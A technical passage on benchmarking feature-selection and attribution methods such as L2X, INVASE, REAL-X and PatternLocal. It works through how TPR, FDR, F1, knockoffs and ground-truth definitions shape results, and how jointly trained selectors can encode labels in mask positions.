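| Orange skin (sum of four squares) | 4 | 2.5 | All were near perfect, L2X and LIME most consistently |
| Nonlinear additive | 4 | 2.5 | L2X did best |
| Switch | 5 | 3 | L2X did best |

The median rank can be perfect even when some relevant features are ranked badly. If the five relevant features of a switch input have ranks 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the median rank is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking, but a mask of the top five features would include only three of them. The XOR result doesn't have this weakness because XOR has two relevant features, and the median of two ranks equals their mean.

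The mean rank R of the relevant features counts every miss, and it converts directly into the area under the ROC curve for that input:

AUROC = 1 − (R − (s + 1)/2) / (D − s).

For the ranks above, R is 5 and the AUROC is 0.60. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.50, whatever the size of the relevant set, so the AUROC suits data sets where s varies. But it weights the order near the bottom of the list, which few users read, as heavily as the order near the top.

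L2X is still trained with a fixed mask size, k, whichever of the two scores is used. Chen and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant features, which gave L2X information that LIME and SHAP neither needed nor received. Training a method to pick the best four of ten features also does little to make it rank the other six sensibly.

The F1 score, 2t/(k + s), can be used with masks of different sizes and penalises both missed and surplus features. On S1, a perfect selector of varying size scores 1, while perfect selectors with k fixed at 4 and 5 both average about 0.87. Adding a feature raises the expected F1 only if its probability of being relevant is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.80, adding a feature with a 45% chance of being relevant therefore raises the expected score, even though the feature is probably irrelevant.

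*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2022) uses F1 to compare methods with different mask sizes. Its selector, LSPIN, is penalized for each feature it selects and, optionally, for giving similar inputs different masks. In one of the paper's data sets, x21 takes three values and determines whether the outcome depends on x1·x2, x2·x3 or x3·x4. Three of the 21 features are therefore relevant for each input, x21 and the two in the product. LSPIN had an F1 of 1, L2X 0.61 and INVASE 0.15.

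Nonlinear STG, which selects the same features for every input, had an F1 of 0.75. A constant mask of all five features that ever matter (x1 to x4 and x21) would have the same score, because 2 × 3/(5 + 3) = 0.75. So a constant mask can have a higher F1 than L2X even when the relevant features change from input to input. This can't be seen from the scores of random masks, and a benchmark of varying masks should include the best constant mask as a reference.

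When every method sets its own size, TPR and FDR often disagree about which is best. Ellinson and colleagues applied the Syn4 formula to real credit-card data with highly correlated features and report these medians over 20 runs:

| Selector | TPR | FDR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 87 | 34 | 74 |
| REAL-X | 63 | 35 | 62 |
| INVASE | 58 | 31 | 57 |

INVASE has the lowest FDR and also the lowest TPR. Hide&Seek is well ahead on F1, which seems reasonable here, since its FDR is only three points higher than INVASE's and its TPR is 29 points higher.

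Unequal masks are less of a problem when the better method also selects fewer features. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.5% with 7 pixels for LSPIN without the similarity penalty, 97.0% with 10 pixels for REAL-X, and 85.1% with 11 pixels for INVASE. LSPIN's higher accuracy can't come from larger masks, although accuracy alone doesn't show that it selected the right pixels.

### Mean and pooled false discovery rates

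When masks vary in size, the FDR depends on how the evaluator averages it. Suppose a selector produces one mask with a single feature, which is correct, and another with nine features, three of them correct. Their FDRs are 0 and 6/9, so the mean FDR is 0.33. Pooling the selections gives six wrong features out of ten, an FDR of 0.60.

The mean treats each explanation equally, and pooling treats each selected feature equally. The mean is the natural choice if each user sees one explanation. If a laboratory plans to follow up every selected gene, the pooled rate tells it what share of the work will be wasted. The two are related by

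pooled FDR = mean FDR + Cov(k, FDR) / mean k,

where Cov is the covariance across inputs. If all masks have the same size, the covariance is zero and the rates agree. If larger masks contain a higher share of wrong features, as in the example, the pooled rate is higher.

A selector can have a lower mean FDR than another even though it makes more mistakes. Suppose both inputs in the example have three relevant features, and a second method selects five features for each input, including all three relevant ones. It makes six correct selections and four wrong ones, while the first selector makes four correct and six wrong. But the second method's mean FDR is 0.40, higher than the first selector's 0.33.

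Concentrating the errors in a few masks lowers the mean FDR further. On S1, a perfect ranking with k = 5 makes an average of one wrong selection per input and has an FDR of 0.20. A selector of varying size could make the same number of mistakes by selecting all 11 features on a sixth of the inputs, all with x11 positive, and only the correct features on the rest. Its average mask size would still be five and its pooled FDR 0.20, but its mean FDR would be only 0.09.

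This also limits what a reader can infer from published tables. The formula k = s·TPR / (1 − FDR) gives the average mask size if the size is constant or the FDR is pooled. For the masks of one and nine features, with three relevant features each, the mean TPR is 0.67 and the mean FDR is 0.33. The formula gives an average size of three, but the actual average is five. Estimates of INVASE's mask sizes from its mean rates are therefore rough, unless its FDR is zero.

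An empty mask has an FDR of 0/0. The usual convention sets this to zero because a method that selects nothing makes no false discoveries. A selector can then lower its mean FDR by returning empty masks. If half of its selections are wrong on every input, and it empties its masks on a random half of the inputs, its mean FDR falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Its TPR also halves, so the two rates should be reported together. Averaging the FDR over non-empty masks, and stating the share of empty ones, avoids the problem. The pooled rate also stays at 0.50, because empty masks add nothing to the number of false selections or the total number of selections.

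### Choosing the size from an error target

An evaluator measures all these FDRs after the selection, using the known set of relevant features. A procedure that controls the FDR in advance starts from an acceptable rate, q, and selects as many features as it can while keeping the expected FDR at or below q. It doesn't require knowing the relevant features, but its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about the data.

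The best-known procedure comes from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* by Benjamini and Hochberg (1995). It needs a p-value for each feature, which is the probability that an irrelevant feature would produce evidence at least as strong as that observed. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·q/m, and selects the features with the i smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the expected FDR is at most q times the share of features that are irrelevant.

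With 11 features and q = 0.20, the first six limits are 0.018, 0.036, 0.055, 0.073, 0.091 and 0.109. If one input has p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.25, the procedure selects three features. If another has p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, with the rest above 0.25, it selects five. The same q therefore produces masks of different sizes, as S1 requires.

The guarantee applies to an average over many repetitions, so a single mask may contain a much larger share of errors. Benjamini and Hochberg define the rate as the expected proportion of false discoveries per selection, counting an empty selection as zero. This definition corresponds to the mean FDR, so the pooled rate can exceed q.

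An evaluator could match methods in a benchmark by a common FDR instead of a common size, but a fixed size would still be a disadvantage. On S1, a perfect ranking with an FDR limit of 0.10 has to stop at k = 3, because k = 4 gives an FDR of 0.125. Its TPR is then 0.80, while a perfect selector of varying size has a TPR of 1. Matching the measured FDR also does not guarantee the FDR on new data, where the relevant features are unknown.

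### Knockoffs

LIME and SHAP scores are not p-values, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't use them directly. Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, can control the FDR with almost any importance score. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also contain no information about the label beyond what the original features provide. Generating them without using the labels ensures this.

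The analyst computes an importance score for each feature and its knockoff, and subtracts the second from the first to get a difference W. A relevant feature should usually beat its copy, giving a large positive W. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W ≥ t. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

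(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects the features with W ≥ t. If 12 features pass the threshold and one falls below −t, the ratio is 2/12 = 0.17, which meets a target of 0.20.

In *Panning for Gold* (2018), Candès, Fan and colleagues extended the method so that it needs no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but it requires knowing the features' joint distribution. That is easy for S1, where the features are independent and fresh Gaussian draws are valid knockoffs. For images or medical records, someone has to estimate the distribution, often with a neural network. If the copies are imperfect, a model may rely more on the originals for reasons unrelated to relevance, and the guarantee can fail.

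The 1 in the numerator makes the procedure unsuitable for very small masks. With q = 0.20, a non-empty selection needs at least five features, since 1/5 = 0.20. Syn1 has only two relevant features, so at least 60% of the features in any such selection would be false discoveries. The procedure can therefore keep the FDR at or below 0.20 on Syn1 only by selecting nothing at least two thirds of the time. Knockoffs are better suited to genetics, where a study may find dozens of relevant variants among thousands.

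In the INVASE results that Peng and colleagues reprint, knockoffs have a TPR of 10% and an FDR of 70% on Syn1. An older version of the threshold rule leaves out the 1 and does not control the ordinary FDR. If the software used that version with an importance score that misses the product of x1 and x2, it would often select a feature that scored higher than its copy by chance, which could explain much of the 70% FDR.

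On Syn4, knockoffs had a TPR of 38.8% and an FDR of 35.1%. This FDR does not show that the control failed, because the standard method selects one set of features for the whole data set and its guarantee limits only false discoveries in the sense of features that never matter. Seven features matter for at least some samples in Syn4, so a method that selected exactly those seven would make no false discoveries by this definition. The benchmark would still count four of the seven as wrong when x11 is negative and two when it is positive, for an average FDR of 43%.

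### Error control for local explanations

*Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees* (Gimenez and Zou, 2019) extends knockoffs to features that matter only in part of the data. The procedure selects a separate set for each region of the feature space and controls a version of the FDR suited to these regions. The paper also describes an algorithm that looks for regions where the selected sets differ.

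Even a perfect result of this kind would not match the benchmark on S1. If the inputs are split into one region where x11 is negative and another where it is positive, the same formula always applies within each region, so x11 no longer affects the label there. The procedure should then select x1 and x2 in one region and x3 to x6 in the other. Because the benchmark also counts x11 as relevant, the TPR would be 0.73, with an FDR of 0. All inputs in a region also share one mask, and the procedure needs enough inputs in each region to detect which features matter there.

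Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain a trained model instead of the data, one input at a time. For a given feature, they test whether the model's output on the real input differs significantly from its output when an uninformative substitute replaces that feature. They propose one test that provably controls the FDR but is too slow for large problems, and an approximate test that they apply to image and language models. The guarantee requires substitutes drawn from the correct distribution of the feature given the rest of the input, which the conditional version of SHAP also has to estimate.

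Tests of this kind can require a very large number of model runs when the input is large. Comparing one real value with n random substitutes can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1). To select a single pixel out of 784 at q = 0.20, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.20/784, or about 0.00026. That takes 3,919 substitutes for each pixel, or about three million model runs to explain one image. Far fewer substitutes are needed when many pixels pass together. If 78 pass, each needs a p-value of at most about 0.02, which 50 substitutes can provide.

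## What counts as a false positive

Whether a selected feature counts as a false positive depends on which features the benchmark's designers defined as relevant. For images, no formula determines this, so the same mask can have an FDR of 0 or 0.36 depending on where the designers draw the boundary of the relevant region.

### Exact relevant sets

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, label data with simple formulas. In their RING data set, the label is positive when the first two features, each between 0 and 1, place a point on a ring around the centre of a square. In XOR, it is positive when one of two features is above 0.5 and the other below. All other features are random decoys, bringing the total to as many as 2,048. The relevant features are known exactly because nothing else affects the label.

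When the formula that generates the labels is known, an evaluator must still choose which features count as relevant to a single input. In the combined data set RING+XOR, a point is positive if its first two features meet the ring condition or its next two meet the XOR condition. The data set as a whole has four relevant features, but for a point on the ring, the first two are enough to guarantee a positive label. A selector that keeps only those two for this point has a TPR of 1 if the smallest sufficient subset counts as relevant, and 0.5 if all four features do. Passemiers and colleagues average the scores over many inputs and rank the features once for the whole data set, so the set of four suits their test, but it would be the wrong set for judging L2X or LEX one input at a time.

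Correlated features make it harder to decide what counts as a false positive. A fifth data set from Passemiers and colleagues contains features that cause the label, features that merely correlate with it (for example, because they share a cause with it) and irrelevant ones. It has 7 relevant features under the narrower definition and 81 under the wider one. If the 81 include the 7, a mask of those 81 features has an FDR of 74/81, or 0.91, under the narrower definition and 0 under the wider one. S1, S2 and S3 avoid this problem because their features are independent.

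### Maximal ground truth

For images, Senetaire and colleagues use a maximal ground truth, a region that contains all the useful pixels along with some that a method need not select. Each SP-MNIST image has a digit and a FashionMNIST clothing picture side by side in random order, and the digit determines the label. The relevant set is the digit's whole panel, 784 of the 1,568 pixels. In SP-FashionMNIST, the clothing determines the label, so the relevant set is the clothing panel.

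At a selection rate of 10%, a mask has 157 pixels, and the rates have unusual limits:

| Mask of 157 pixels | TPR | FPR | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the digit's panel | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| All in the clothing panel | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

The relevant set is five times as large as the mask, so even a perfect mask contains only a fifth of it, and the best possible TPR is 0.20. An FPR of 0.20 is the worst possible result, though it might look harmless. The FDR is the easiest of the three to read here because it runs from 0 for a perfect mask to 1 for the worst, with random masks in the middle.

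Missed pixels matter little in this benchmark because an average digit has only about 149 lit pixels and the rest of its panel is black. A mask that covers only the strokes leaves out more than 600 pixels counted as relevant, but loses little that a classifier needs. Enlarging the mask to the whole panel would raise the TPR to 1 but make the explanation less specific.

Selections in the clothing panel matter much more. The clothing picture is independent of the digit, so its pixels carry no information about which digit is present. Senetaire and colleagues argue that a classifier with enough information from the digit's panel should not need the other one. A very small mask might not provide enough, since a handful of pixels might not be enough to identify which panel holds the digit, and a clothing pixel could help with that. A 10% mask, however, has room for every lit pixel of an average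 digit.

If every pixel in the digit's panel counts as relevant, a mask of 157 black pixels from the panel's edge scores as well as one that traces the digit. An evaluator could instead count only the lit pixels as relevant, but then some useful black pixels would be false positives. The black gap on the left side of a 3, for instance, distinguishes it from an 8. Suppose a mask contains 100 lit pixels and 57 black ones, all in the digit's panel. Its TPR is 0.20 and its FDR is 0 if the whole panel counts as relevant, but they rise to 0.67 and 0.36 if only the lit pixels do.

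The average FDR on SP-MNIST also does not show how the errors are spread across images. A value of 0.20 could mean 31 wrong pixels in every image, or masks that lie entirely in the wrong panel for one image in five. A selector that always chose the left panel would have an average FDR of 0.50, the same as random masks, although its FDR on any single image would be 0 or 1. A histogram of the FDR for each image would distinguish these cases.

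### The box around the mouth

In CelebA Smile, the task is to predict whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The original CelebA data set marks the two corners of the mouth in each photograph. Senetaire and colleagues use these marks to draw a rectangle centred on the mouth and tilted with it. One side is as long as the mouth and the other is twice as long. They assume a model should use the pixels inside this rectangle.

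Their main text describes the dataset as having a minimal ground truth, while the appendix calls the boxes maximal. The two readings give the error rates different meanings:

| Reading | Missed pixel inside the box | Selected pixel outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: the box contains only pixels that a method must select | An error | Possibly useful extra evidence |
| Maximal: the box contains every useful pixel | Often harmless | An error |

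The TPR is the more informative rate if the box is minimal, and the FDR is if the box is maximal. The maximal reading fits better with the rest of the paper, which describes all its image data sets as having a maximal ground truth and includes the area around the mouth because it may also be useful. A box that includes skin above and below the lips is also unlikely to be the smallest region that reveals a smile.

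However, the box may not be maximal either. Smiling can raise the cheeks and narrow the eyes, and a classifier could use both. The construction of SP-MNIST guarantees that the clothing carries no information about the digit, but CelebA Smile has no such guarantee for the face outside the box. Some of the false positives on CelebA Smile may therefore be correct selections. A method that selected only the eyes would have an FDR of 1 even if it predicted smiles well.

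The box's area grows with the square of the mouth's length. A mouth 30 pixels long gives a box of 1,800 pixels, or 11% of the 128 × 128 image. If smiling stretches the same mouth to 36 pixels, the box grows to 2,592 pixels. A 10% mask has 102 blocks of 16 pixels, or 1,632 pixels. If we ignore blocks that straddle the edge of the box, the mask's highest possible TPR falls from 0.91 to 0.63 when the person smiles, and the FDR of a random mask falls from 0.89 to 0.84. The label therefore affects the scores even if the method works equally well on smiling and unsmiling faces. Reporting the two groups separately would show this effect.

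### The model's truth and the data's truth

All these relevant sets come from the data, while a post-hoc method describes a trained model. If an SP-MNIST classifier has learned to use clothing pixels, an accurate explanation should include them, but the benchmark will count each one as a false positive.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that a heat map highlighting the wrong part of an image may faithfully reflect a flawed model or misrepresent a sound one. A heat map that looks right is also ambiguous, because a flawed model and an unfaithful explanation can together produce a plausible picture. According to the review, a real ground truth for explanations would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Passemiers and colleagues also call the notion of a salient pixel "intrinsically model-dependent",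 although they still test methods against sets taken from the data.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, defend using the data to decide what counts as a false positive. They argue that people often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a highlighted region in a scan, for example, may conclude that the region is related to the disease. With artificial data, researchers can measure objectively whether a method meets this expectation. Clark, Wilming and Haufe also doubt that faithfulness tests, which measure how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, can replace such measurements. In earlier work, the same group found that these tests can give high scores to explanations that highlight features unrelated to the label.

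This is a good argument about what many users want, but an accurate explanation of a flawed model is still not an error. A hospital checking a classifier for flaws would want to see exactly the features that the benchmark penalises.

Clark and colleagues accept a related objection, that a model may use only some of the relevant features. In their simplest task, an image contains either a T shape near the top left or an L shape near the bottom right. The absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L, so they count both positions as relevant in every image. But a model could solve the task by looking only at the top left, and a perfect explanation of that model would miss about half of the relevant features while making no false selections. They therefore prefer measures that penalise false positives more heavily than misses. These measures still penalise a method for correctly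 explaining a model that relies on irrelevant features.

The usual safeguard is to explain only accurate models. Clark and colleagues require a test accuracy of at least 80% and evaluate only images that every suitable classifier gets right. The classifiers that Senetaire and colleagues explain with LIME and SHAP have accuracies of about 97% on SP-MNIST and 92% on CelebA Smile. A highly accurate model has probably found the relevant features, but it may also respond to irrelevant ones.

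An evaluator could check this more directly by changing the irrelevant part of the input. On SP-MNIST, this would mean keeping the digit, swapping in a different clothing picture and recording how much the classifier's output changes. If the output hardly ever changes, selections in the clothing panel are mistakes by the explanation method, whichever definition of truth is used. If it often changes, the FDR overstates the method's mistakes. Such selections are harder to justify for a selector trained in situ, because its training target is the true label.

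### Features that cancel noise

A feature that is unrelated to the label may also be useful to an accurate model if it helps the model remove noise from another feature. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. In a photograph, for example, part of the background may show how bright the lighting is, which helps a model correct the brightness of the object even if the background is unrelated to what the object is.

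Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a two-feature example. Let s be the signal and d an independent disturbance, and suppose the model receives

x1 = s + d and x2 = d.

The model can recover the signal exactly by computing x1 − x2, with weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although x2 contains no signal.

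The suppressor can even come first in a ranking. Suppose s = 1 and d = −3, so x1 = −2 and x2 = −3. If s and d both have mean zero, Shapley values that treat the features as independent are −2 for x1 and 3 for x2, which add up to the correct signal of 1. A mask with one feature would then select x2. If s and d are standard Gaussian, this happens on 35% of inputs. Accounting for the correlation between the features doesn't solve the problem, because the conditional Shapley values for the same input are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2.

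Whether selecting x2 is a false positive depends on the definition of relevance. Clark and colleagues require a relevant feature to have a statistical association with the label, or to be connected to it by construction. By this rule, x2 is irrelevant. Jethani and colleagues look for the smallest subset that predicts the label as well as the full input does, and by that rule x2 is relevant. Suppose the label is the sign of s. Using x1 alone, the best prediction is right 75% of the time, and with x2 it is always right. Adding a third feature, x3, that is pure noise shows how the two rules score masks of two features:

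| Mask | Best accuracy | TPR and FDR if only x1 is relevant | TPR and FDR if x1 and x2 are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 100% | 1 and 0.50 | 1 and 0 |
| x1, x3 | 75% | 1 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Under the association rule, the two masks have identical scores, although one allows perfect predictions and the other adds no predictive information beyond x1. Selectors learn to keep features that improve prediction, so a selector that works as intended would choose the first mask, but it would score no higher than one that chose the second.

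The association rule also needs its clause about construction, because in the first case of S1 neither x1 nor x2 is associated with the label by itself, so a test of one feature at a time would exclude both. They count as relevant because the designers wrote them into the formula for the label, while the disturbance d entered only through the formula for the inputs. This distinction is reasonable for studying causes but harder to defend in a benchmark for selectors, because in both examples the feature improves prediction only in combination with another.

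### XAI-TRIS

XAI-TRIS tests how often attribution methods highlight suppressors in images. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a model has to distinguish shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, against a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- In LIN, a T or an L appears in a fixed position and adds to the background.
- MULT uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape multiplies the background.
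- In RIGID, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In XOR, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match.

The relevant set consists of the pixels in the shapes, including their slightly blurred edges. Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor.

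The accuracies suggest that models use them. On the LIN task, a linear model reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the image, and 100% with smoothed noise when the weight was only 0.02. The fainter shape was easier to detect, as one would expect if the model used surrounding pixels to subtract the noise.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME and several versions of SHAP, on a linear model and two kinds of neural network. They used three measures. The first, precision, is the share of top-scoring pixels that are relevant when the number selected equals the number of relevant pixels. At that mask size, precision equals the TPR. The second, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how much importance would have to be moved, and how far, to place it all on the relevant pixels, so a wrong pixel beside the shape is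 penalized less than one in a far corner. The third, importance mass accuracy, is the share of total importance that falls on relevant pixels. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals one minus the FDR.

Importance mass accuracy can be computed without choosing a mask size, but the score expected by chance depends on the size of the relevant set. Before blurring, the two shapes in XOR cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5%, and the thinner shape in RIGID covers 64, or 1.6%. A map that spread its importance evenly would therefore score several times higher on XOR than on RIGID.

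In most cases, smoothed backgrounds led to worse explanations than independent noise did. False-positive importance rose most clearly in the RIGID task. With smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which detects edges and does not use the model, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on RIGID and XOR. Clark and colleagues found too much variation between tasks and models to name a best method.

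The edge filter succeeded partly because of the design. The shapes in RIGID had to be very distinct for the models to reach the required accuracy, and an edge filter easily finds sharp shapes on a smooth background. Still, the results show that a high score on such images is weak evidence that a method has explained the model. The models also apparently used the suppressors, so some of the false positives may accurately reflect what the models did.

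### Removing suppressors from explanations

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method meant to respect both kinds of truth. It starts with the weights of a local linear model, such as LIME's, then scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the linear model's output across similar training inputs. In the two-feature example, the output is x1 − x2 = s. The suppressor x2 equals d, which is unrelated to s, so its score is zero, while x1 keeps a positive score. Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output for this step instead of the true label because scores based on the label would explain the task, not the model.

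On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did better than all the other methods on the XOR and RIGID tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it on RIGID with smoothed backgrounds. Every method with adjustable settings was tuned to bring its maps close to the known relevant pixels. Users can't do this when the relevant pixels are unknown, so their results may be worse in practice.

Results were less favourable in a test on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the share of importance that fell outside the lesions (one minus importance mass accuracy).

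| Method | Share of importance outside the lesions |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.971 |
| PatternLocal | 0.969 |
| Laplace filter | 0.956 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.898 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.894 |

PatternLocal barely improved on LIME, and both did worse than an edge filter. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole superpixels, which fit small lesions poorly, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance, but using the same threshold for every method doesn't guarantee masks of equal size.

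### Salience and what the model learned

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models with known differences to separate what a model relies on from errors in the explanation. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In the confounded version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal. A third version had no watermarks.

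The confounded and balanced models learned different things. The confounded models' AUROC, which measures how well they separate cats from dogs, was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The balanced models stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image. An explanation that reflects the model should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded models.

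For the five attribution methods in the study, which include GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients, the importance given to the watermarked area depended much more on whether the watermark was present than on whether the model had trained on confounded or balanced data. In all three versions, pixels in that area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, while the type of training data explained only 2% to 3%.

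These results weaken the argument that false positives are features the model actually uses. The balanced models may have used the watermark as a suppressor, so some of the importance assigned to it could be accurate. But a method that accurately described both kinds of model should have shown a larger difference between them. The study did not include LIME or any learned selector, so it does not establish that those methods behave the same way.

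The numerical values of the pixels also affected some methods. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had the large values, the models classified equally well, but GradientSHAP went from giving the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present to giving it less.

Such a preference for bright pixels would distort the results on SP-MNIST. The average FashionMNIST clothing panel has 392 lit pixels, about half of its total, compared with 149 in the average digit panel. A method that ignored the model and selected lit pixels at random would have an FDR of about 0.72 on SP-MNIST, much worse than the 0.50 of random masks. On SP-FashionMNIST, where the clothing determines the label, its FDR would be about 0.28. Running each method on both versions would help to reveal this bias, since a method that follows brightness should do far better on SP-FashionMNIST.

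## Why masks of equal size can still carry the answer

A selector receives the whole input before it chooses a mask, so the positions it selects can reveal the label even when the values at those positions do not. This is called encoding. For example, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST image, and its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel can't separate ten digits this well, so the predictor must have relied on the pixel's position.

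### How much a mask can convey

A selector that recognises a 3 can select the fourth pixel, whatever its brightness, and reserve the first three pixels for 0, 1 and 2. The predictor trains alongside the selector, so it can learn this code if the filler for unselected pixels reveals which position the mask selected.

Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues shows that the optimal jointly trained selector never selects more than one feature under three conditions: the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every additional feature raises the penalty. The proof compares the information needed to identify the label with the information that the choice of feature can carry. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits. The position of a single selected pixel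 is therefore enough for perfect predictions, and selecting a second would only add to the penalty.

Another lemma covers labels that the input does not fully determine. On S1, for example, a mask that selects one feature can take 11 forms. If each form stands for one of 11 evenly spaced probabilities that y = 1, from 0 to 1, the predictor can always be within five percentage points of the true probability without using any feature's value.

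Larger masks can carry far more information. Five of 11 features can be selected in 462 ways, so the choice can carry up to 8.9 bits, while a choice of 78 of 784 pixels can carry about 360 bits. Giving every method the same mask size therefore doesn't make their predictive accuracies comparable. A method with higher accuracy at the same size may have selected better features, or its predictor may have learned a better code.

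### What the error rates catch and what they miss

The TPR, FPR and FDR do not involve the predictor, so a code can't improve them directly. Suppose a selector for SP-MNIST uses ten fixed patterns of 157 pixels, one for each digit. Its predictor could be almost perfect, but the digit is equally likely to be in either panel, so on average half of the selected pixels are in the clothing panel. The FDR is 0.50 and the TPR is 0.10, the same as for random masks.

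The FDR and TPR do not reveal the encoding when the selector is slightly more complex. This selector first finds the panel with the digit and then applies one of ten patterns inside that panel. Its FDR is 0 and its TPR is 0.20, both the best possible at this mask size, although the pattern still encodes the digit.

A smaller case, adapted from an example in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, shows the problem. The label is the sum of two independent features, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both are relevant. The mask can contain only one of them, and the selector picks x1 when the two are equal and x2 when they differ.

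| x1 | x2 | Label | Selected feature and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x2 = 0 |

Every entry in the last column corresponds to a single label, so a predictor that uses the code is always right. A selector that always picks x1 allows an accuracy of only 50%. Both selectors have a TPR of 0.50 and an FDR of 0, so these rates can't distinguish them.

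### Leaving out the control-flow feature

Encoding can also leave out a feature that belongs in the mask. On S1, a selector can pick x1 and x2 when x11 is negative and x3 to x6 otherwise. The predictor then applies the right formula without ever receiving x11, because the mask indicates its sign.

Lemma 2 of Jethani and colleagues generalises this to any label that depends on a different set of features in each branch of a decision tree. The proof compares a selector that includes the control-flow features with one that omits them. Both allow equally good predictions, because each set of features identifies its branch, but the selector that omits the control-flow features incurs a smaller penalty. Joint training with a penalty therefore favours the incomplete explanation.

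In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, troponin, which doctors measure in the blood to check for heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. An explanation that showed only the scan would omit the reason the scan mattered.

On S1, omitting x11 limits the TPR to 2/3 when x11 is negative and 4/5 when it is positive, for an average of 0.73. The FDR can still be 0 if the mask size varies. If the mask always selects four features, two of them are irrelevant when x11 is negative, and the average FDR is 0.25.

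A fixed mask size weakens the pressure to omit x11. With k = 5, the mask has room for x11 in both cases, and leaving it out doesn't make the mask smaller. But the predictor doesn't need x11, so training does little to make the selector include it.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues propose as a test for encoding, scores masks with a separate predictor. During this predictor's training, a coin flip decides whether each feature is visible, regardless of the input or the label. The positions of the visible features therefore carry no information about the label, and the predictor has to learn what their values imply. If trained perfectly, it outputs the true probability of each label given those values. The evaluator then feeds it the masks from the method under test.

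L2X's own predictor reached 96.0% accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected, while EVAL-X reached 11.4% from the same pixels. Always answering "1", the most common digit in the MNIST test set, also gives 11.4%.

REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of this kind, so the selector gains nothing from a private code. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together. Any difference between the two methods should therefore come from how the predictor is trained.

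The table gives their results on S1. The last two columns are AUROCs for predicting the label, first with each method's own predictor and then with EVAL-X.

| Method | Masks with x11 | TPR | FDR | Own AUROC | EVAL-X AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 0.803 | 0.740 |

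INVASE ranks first when evaluated with its own predictor and last when evaluated with EVAL-X. REAL-X has the highest true positive rate, but it also selects more irrelevant features than BASE-X or INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to REAL-X having to predict from random selections.

As in the runs by Ellinson and colleagues, x11 accounts for nearly all of INVASE's misses on S3. INVASE left x11 out of 62.4% of masks, and these omissions make up 12.5 of the 13.7 points by which its TPR fell short of 100%. L2X left x11 out of 38.5% of masks, so x11 accounts for less than half of its misses.

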